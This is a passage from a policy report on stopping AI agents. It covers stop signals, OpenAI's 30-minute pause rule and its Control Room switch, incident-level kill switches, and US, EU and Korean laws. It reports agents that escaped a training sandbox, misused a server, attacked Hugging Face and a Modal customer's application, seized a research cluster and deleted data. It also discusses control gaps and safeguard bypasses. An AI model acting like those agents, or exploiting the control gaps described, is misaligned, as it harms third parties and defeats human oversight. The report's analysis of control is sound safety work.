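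Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages. This would spare most legitimate agents, but not those that need to make a payment.

Signals like these may still be useful when nobody else can stop the agent. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot stop people who have downloaded them from running the model. One agent in KILLBENCH used an open-weight model, a version of Qwen altered to remove its safety training. The two best signals stopped it in 39% and 36% of runs, while the legal notice almost never did.

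Critics say that a kill switch cannot reach released models, and this is true of any switch the developer holds. A hosting company can still turn off the computers that run a harmful copy, and a website can block traffic from it, but neither action affects copies elsewhere.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A developer has much better options for stopping an agent that runs on the developer's own computers, but somebody has to decide to use them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for that decision, which the company adopted after the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

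Under the new rule, staff who are unsure should pause the evaluation. This reverses the burden of proof, since in June staff let the evaluation continue even though they knew that agents were misusing a server. Suppose that after half an hour staff are 90% sure that an alarm is false, and that a needless pause costs $100,000. Pausing is still better if a justified pause would avert more than $900,000 of harm, which is not much for a serious security breach.

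The rule applies to training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all other work in which Astra, a more capable model, uses tools. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules on restarting matter because in July the company restarted its evaluations too early.

The 30 minutes are only part of the delay, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring first picks up the activity. An hour could therefore pass before anyone pauses it. That would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal needed only about an hour. An hour's delay increases harm by about 12% if the harm doubles every six hours, and multiplies it by 64 if it doubles every ten minutes.

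OpenAI has not always been that quick. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. That is five times as long as the rule gives staff to investigate, although the rule's clock starts only when they are paged.

OpenAI's eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, with milder responses for lesser ones. In July, it already had a mild response for its model built for long tasks: a monitor could pause a single session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user could resume the work if the alarm was false. A false alarm would then delay the user by only a few minutes, so the monitor can be sensitive.

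The company has also accepted expensive pauses after a serious incident. It stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. These decisions count against the view that a company will never use a kill switch on itself. But it made them while the whole industry was watching, and they don't show whether staff would take the harder step of pausing a valuable run at night because of an alarm that is probably false.

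### A switch that works in 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping or pausing its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks these jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause one. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, connects the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected stop.

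凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. Whenever a job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

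Unlike in the shutdown experiments, the model does not have to cooperate with any of this. It simply produces no more text.

Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models. If it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission to run until the service is working again. This suits research, where a needless stop mainly wastes OpenAI's time and money. The same design could be dangerous in software that a hospital relies on, because a fault in the stopping mechanism would also shut down the hospital's system. OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements for emergencies and for taking a model out of service.

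The 35 seconds the switch takes are about 2% of the half hour staff have to investigate, so making the switch instantaneous would save little time unless the decision also became faster. The monitor can now pause some jobs itself, depending on the risk, which saves much more time. But an agent deleted the data at PocketOS in nine seconds, so Control Room cannot replace a check before each irreversible action.

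Other developers' commitments are harder to compare because many concern whether to develop or release a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to activate a kill switch if they could not mitigate intolerable risks. The promise has no 30-minute limit and does not specify which risks are intolerable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that such proposals govern the pace of development and do not settle how to stop a system that is already running. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its internal evaluations comes closer to stopping a running system, but it was a single broad measure in response to past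 incidents, so it does not show how quickly staff would act on a new alarm.

### Who could have stopped the July attack

Feldgoise and colleagues, who sort kill switches by the level at which they act, recommend that officials establish where an incident is coming from and which action would halt it with the least disruption before ordering a shutdown. Officials also need to know who controls that action, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked.

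In July 2026 nobody could answer the first question for several days, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it and OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. On 9 July one agent also took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, which gave it a base for later attacks. The table applies the idea of levels to this incident.

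| Level | What someone could have stopped | Who controlled it | What else the stop would have affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One agent's attempt at a task | OpenAI's evaluation staff | Almost nothing, but about 1,200 agents were on the message board |
| Model | All use of the research model behind most of the attack | OpenAI | Other research with that model |
| Shared software | The package server that held the message board | OpenAI | Other jobs that needed software packages |
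| Network | Connections from the research environment to the internet | OpenAI | Legitimate research that needed those connections |
| Other companies' services | Stolen logins and programs the agents had started | Hugging Face, Modal and Modal's customer | Genuine users of the same accounts and servers |
| Data centre | The computers running the agents | OpenAI or the owner of the building | Every other job on those computers |

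The agents in this case needed OpenAI's computers to produce every new action, so stopping the models there would have ended the agents' decisions everywhere at once. That is almost the single off switch that critics often say AI lacks. Programs the agents had already started at other companies might still have kept running, so those companies would have had to clean up.

The objection would have been much stronger if the agents had moved a model's weights to other computers, because the copies could have kept running even if OpenAI had shut down its entire research operation.

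Hugging Face eventually stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which shows that a victim can act even when it cannot identify the attacker. But this protected only Hugging Face and moved the problem elsewhere. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats interruptibility as a design principle, meaning that systems should be built so that people can halt them while they run. For agents that use several companies' services, this has to include deciding in advance who will contact whom to halt them. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, which would add another level of interruption, controlled by the marketplace's operator. The operator could pause trading without access to anyone's model,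 but it would need its own rules for compensating traders after a false alarm.

### The escalator at Davis station

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and became caught in the steps. The danger was easy to see and nobody needed permission to press the marked stop button nearby, but people passed him without pressing it for more than twenty minutes, until an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses the case to argue that stopping is an institutional practice and that the device is only one part of it.

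AI incidents are usually harder to recognise. Perez argues that a law on stopping them has to settle what someone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation but had no clear answer to the question of what evidence would justify stopping it.

Perez's own data complicate his argument. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm using rules he had set in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, he asked what was missing. For informational, economic and social harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution that could act. For physical harms and incidents involving agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system.

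So for the systems that most concern advocates of early interruption, the device was more often the missing part. The figures are rough because a language model judged what might have worked in each case, and they cover many kinds of harm that have little to do with runaway behaviour. Still, they suggest that agents need better controls as well as better rules for using them. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it introduced its 30-minute rule in August and the faster switch in November.

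### When the US government stopped a model

The clearest example of a large shutdown followed a government order and did not involve a runaway system. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

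This is good evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model for all its users, and that broad shutdowns harm people who have done nothing wrong. The order was about foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Although it was a security measure, it also temporarily cut off organisations that used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. A company able to suspend only one group of users, or one kind of request, could have complied with much less disruption.

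Anthropic restored access in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had concerned the government. Perez praises this kind of gradual, evidence-based return and complains that laws about stopping AI almost entirely neglect it.

The episode also bears on the fear that officials would abuse a kill switch. The government cited the bypass as its reason but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders could not judge who was right. A government with the same power could use it to punish a company it disliked or to shut down a service just before an election.

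But officials already had this power and used it through export controls, without any kill-switch law. A well-written law could limit them by requiring a published reason, an expiry date and a quick appeal. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A badly written law would give officials a second way to do what they did in June. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to insist on those limits than to have no law.

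### Laws in force

Perez examined 40 laws, guidelines and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explained how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may resume.

| Measure | What it provides on stopping | Status in early December 2026 |
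|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to interrupt high-risk systems | Law, with duties that take effect in stages |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Emergency shutdown of intelligent information services | Law |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models must be able to shut them down fully | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California executive order of 18 September 2026 | The state should advance the creation of an AI kill switch | Issued; recommendations followed on 18 November |
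| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers must keep the ability to stop powerful systems, and officials could order them to | Bill in committee |

The European rule requires a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. The safe state is the most valuable part of the rule, because an abrupt stop can leave work in a dangerous condition, as with the hospital records that an agent has only half moved. But as Perez notes, the Act gives little detail about what a safe state is, who should press the button or who is responsible if nobody does.

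The rule is also narrower than it might sound, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by what people use them for, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. An experimental agent in a company's laboratory could be much more dangerous than a hiring program without being high-risk under the Act.

The United States has no federal law for stopping AI systems. A presidential order of June 2026 recognises risks from advanced models and agents, but Perez finds that it does not specify who may halt them. The state AI laws he reviewed impose reporting, assessment or disclosure requirements on companies but give no one the power to interrupt a system. The British government has refused calls for a kill switch.

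### California's veto and its new order

California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". The requirement would have covered training and the copies a developer controlled, but not released weights, which cannot be recalled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

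Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was to the bill's coverage, but kill switches can also create false confidence. If a switch halves the harm from each failure, but managers then feel safe enough to give their agents access that triples the potential harm, the expected harm rises by half.

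A company can guard against this by setting an agent's permissions as if the switch did not exist. It can also rehearse stops, as stock exchanges do. Rehearsals could help it find problems before an emergency, such as a responsible manager who cannot be reached at weekends or a switch that misses one group of computers.

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The recommendations that followed on 18 November 2026 may lead to legislation, but they do not oblige AI companies to build anything. His change of direction is still notable because agents had by then done some of what the bill's opponents regarded as speculative.

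### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill would require AI companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. Throttling slows a system without stopping it, which is useful when many people depend on the service. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

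Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to a system if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

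The bill would probably not have covered the July attack that came just before it, because it applies only to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Some exemption for testing is justified, since companies should be able to run realistic tests without reporting every simulated break-in. But the exemption could end as soon as an agent affects anyone outside the test.

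Read literally, the revenue requirement would also exclude a new system, which cannot have earned anything the year before. The government acted against Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. Lawmakers could cover new systems by counting the whole company's revenue.

The 15-day deadline is also far too long for a first response. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and lost their access two days later. A federal order might help if a problem continues for weeks or a company refuses to act. In a fast incident, the company itself would have to decide when to use the switch, so the useful part of the bill is the requirement to have a working one already.

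According to Broadband Breakfast, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for ignoring an emergency order. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine for ignoring an order would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, it would be about 15% of daily revenue. The largest developers would have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers than from the fine.

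Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill and a proposal from Representative Tom Kean among recent efforts to require kill switches. Lieu's bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence by then, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

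Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that President Donald Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. She also describes AI as one of the few subjects with bipartisan support, and Lieu's bill has had a Republican sponsor from the start.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect what the states do in the meantime. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown is not on that list, but a state kill-switch law would be hard to enforce without incident reports. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter rules, but she had not turned it into a new bill by the end of the month.
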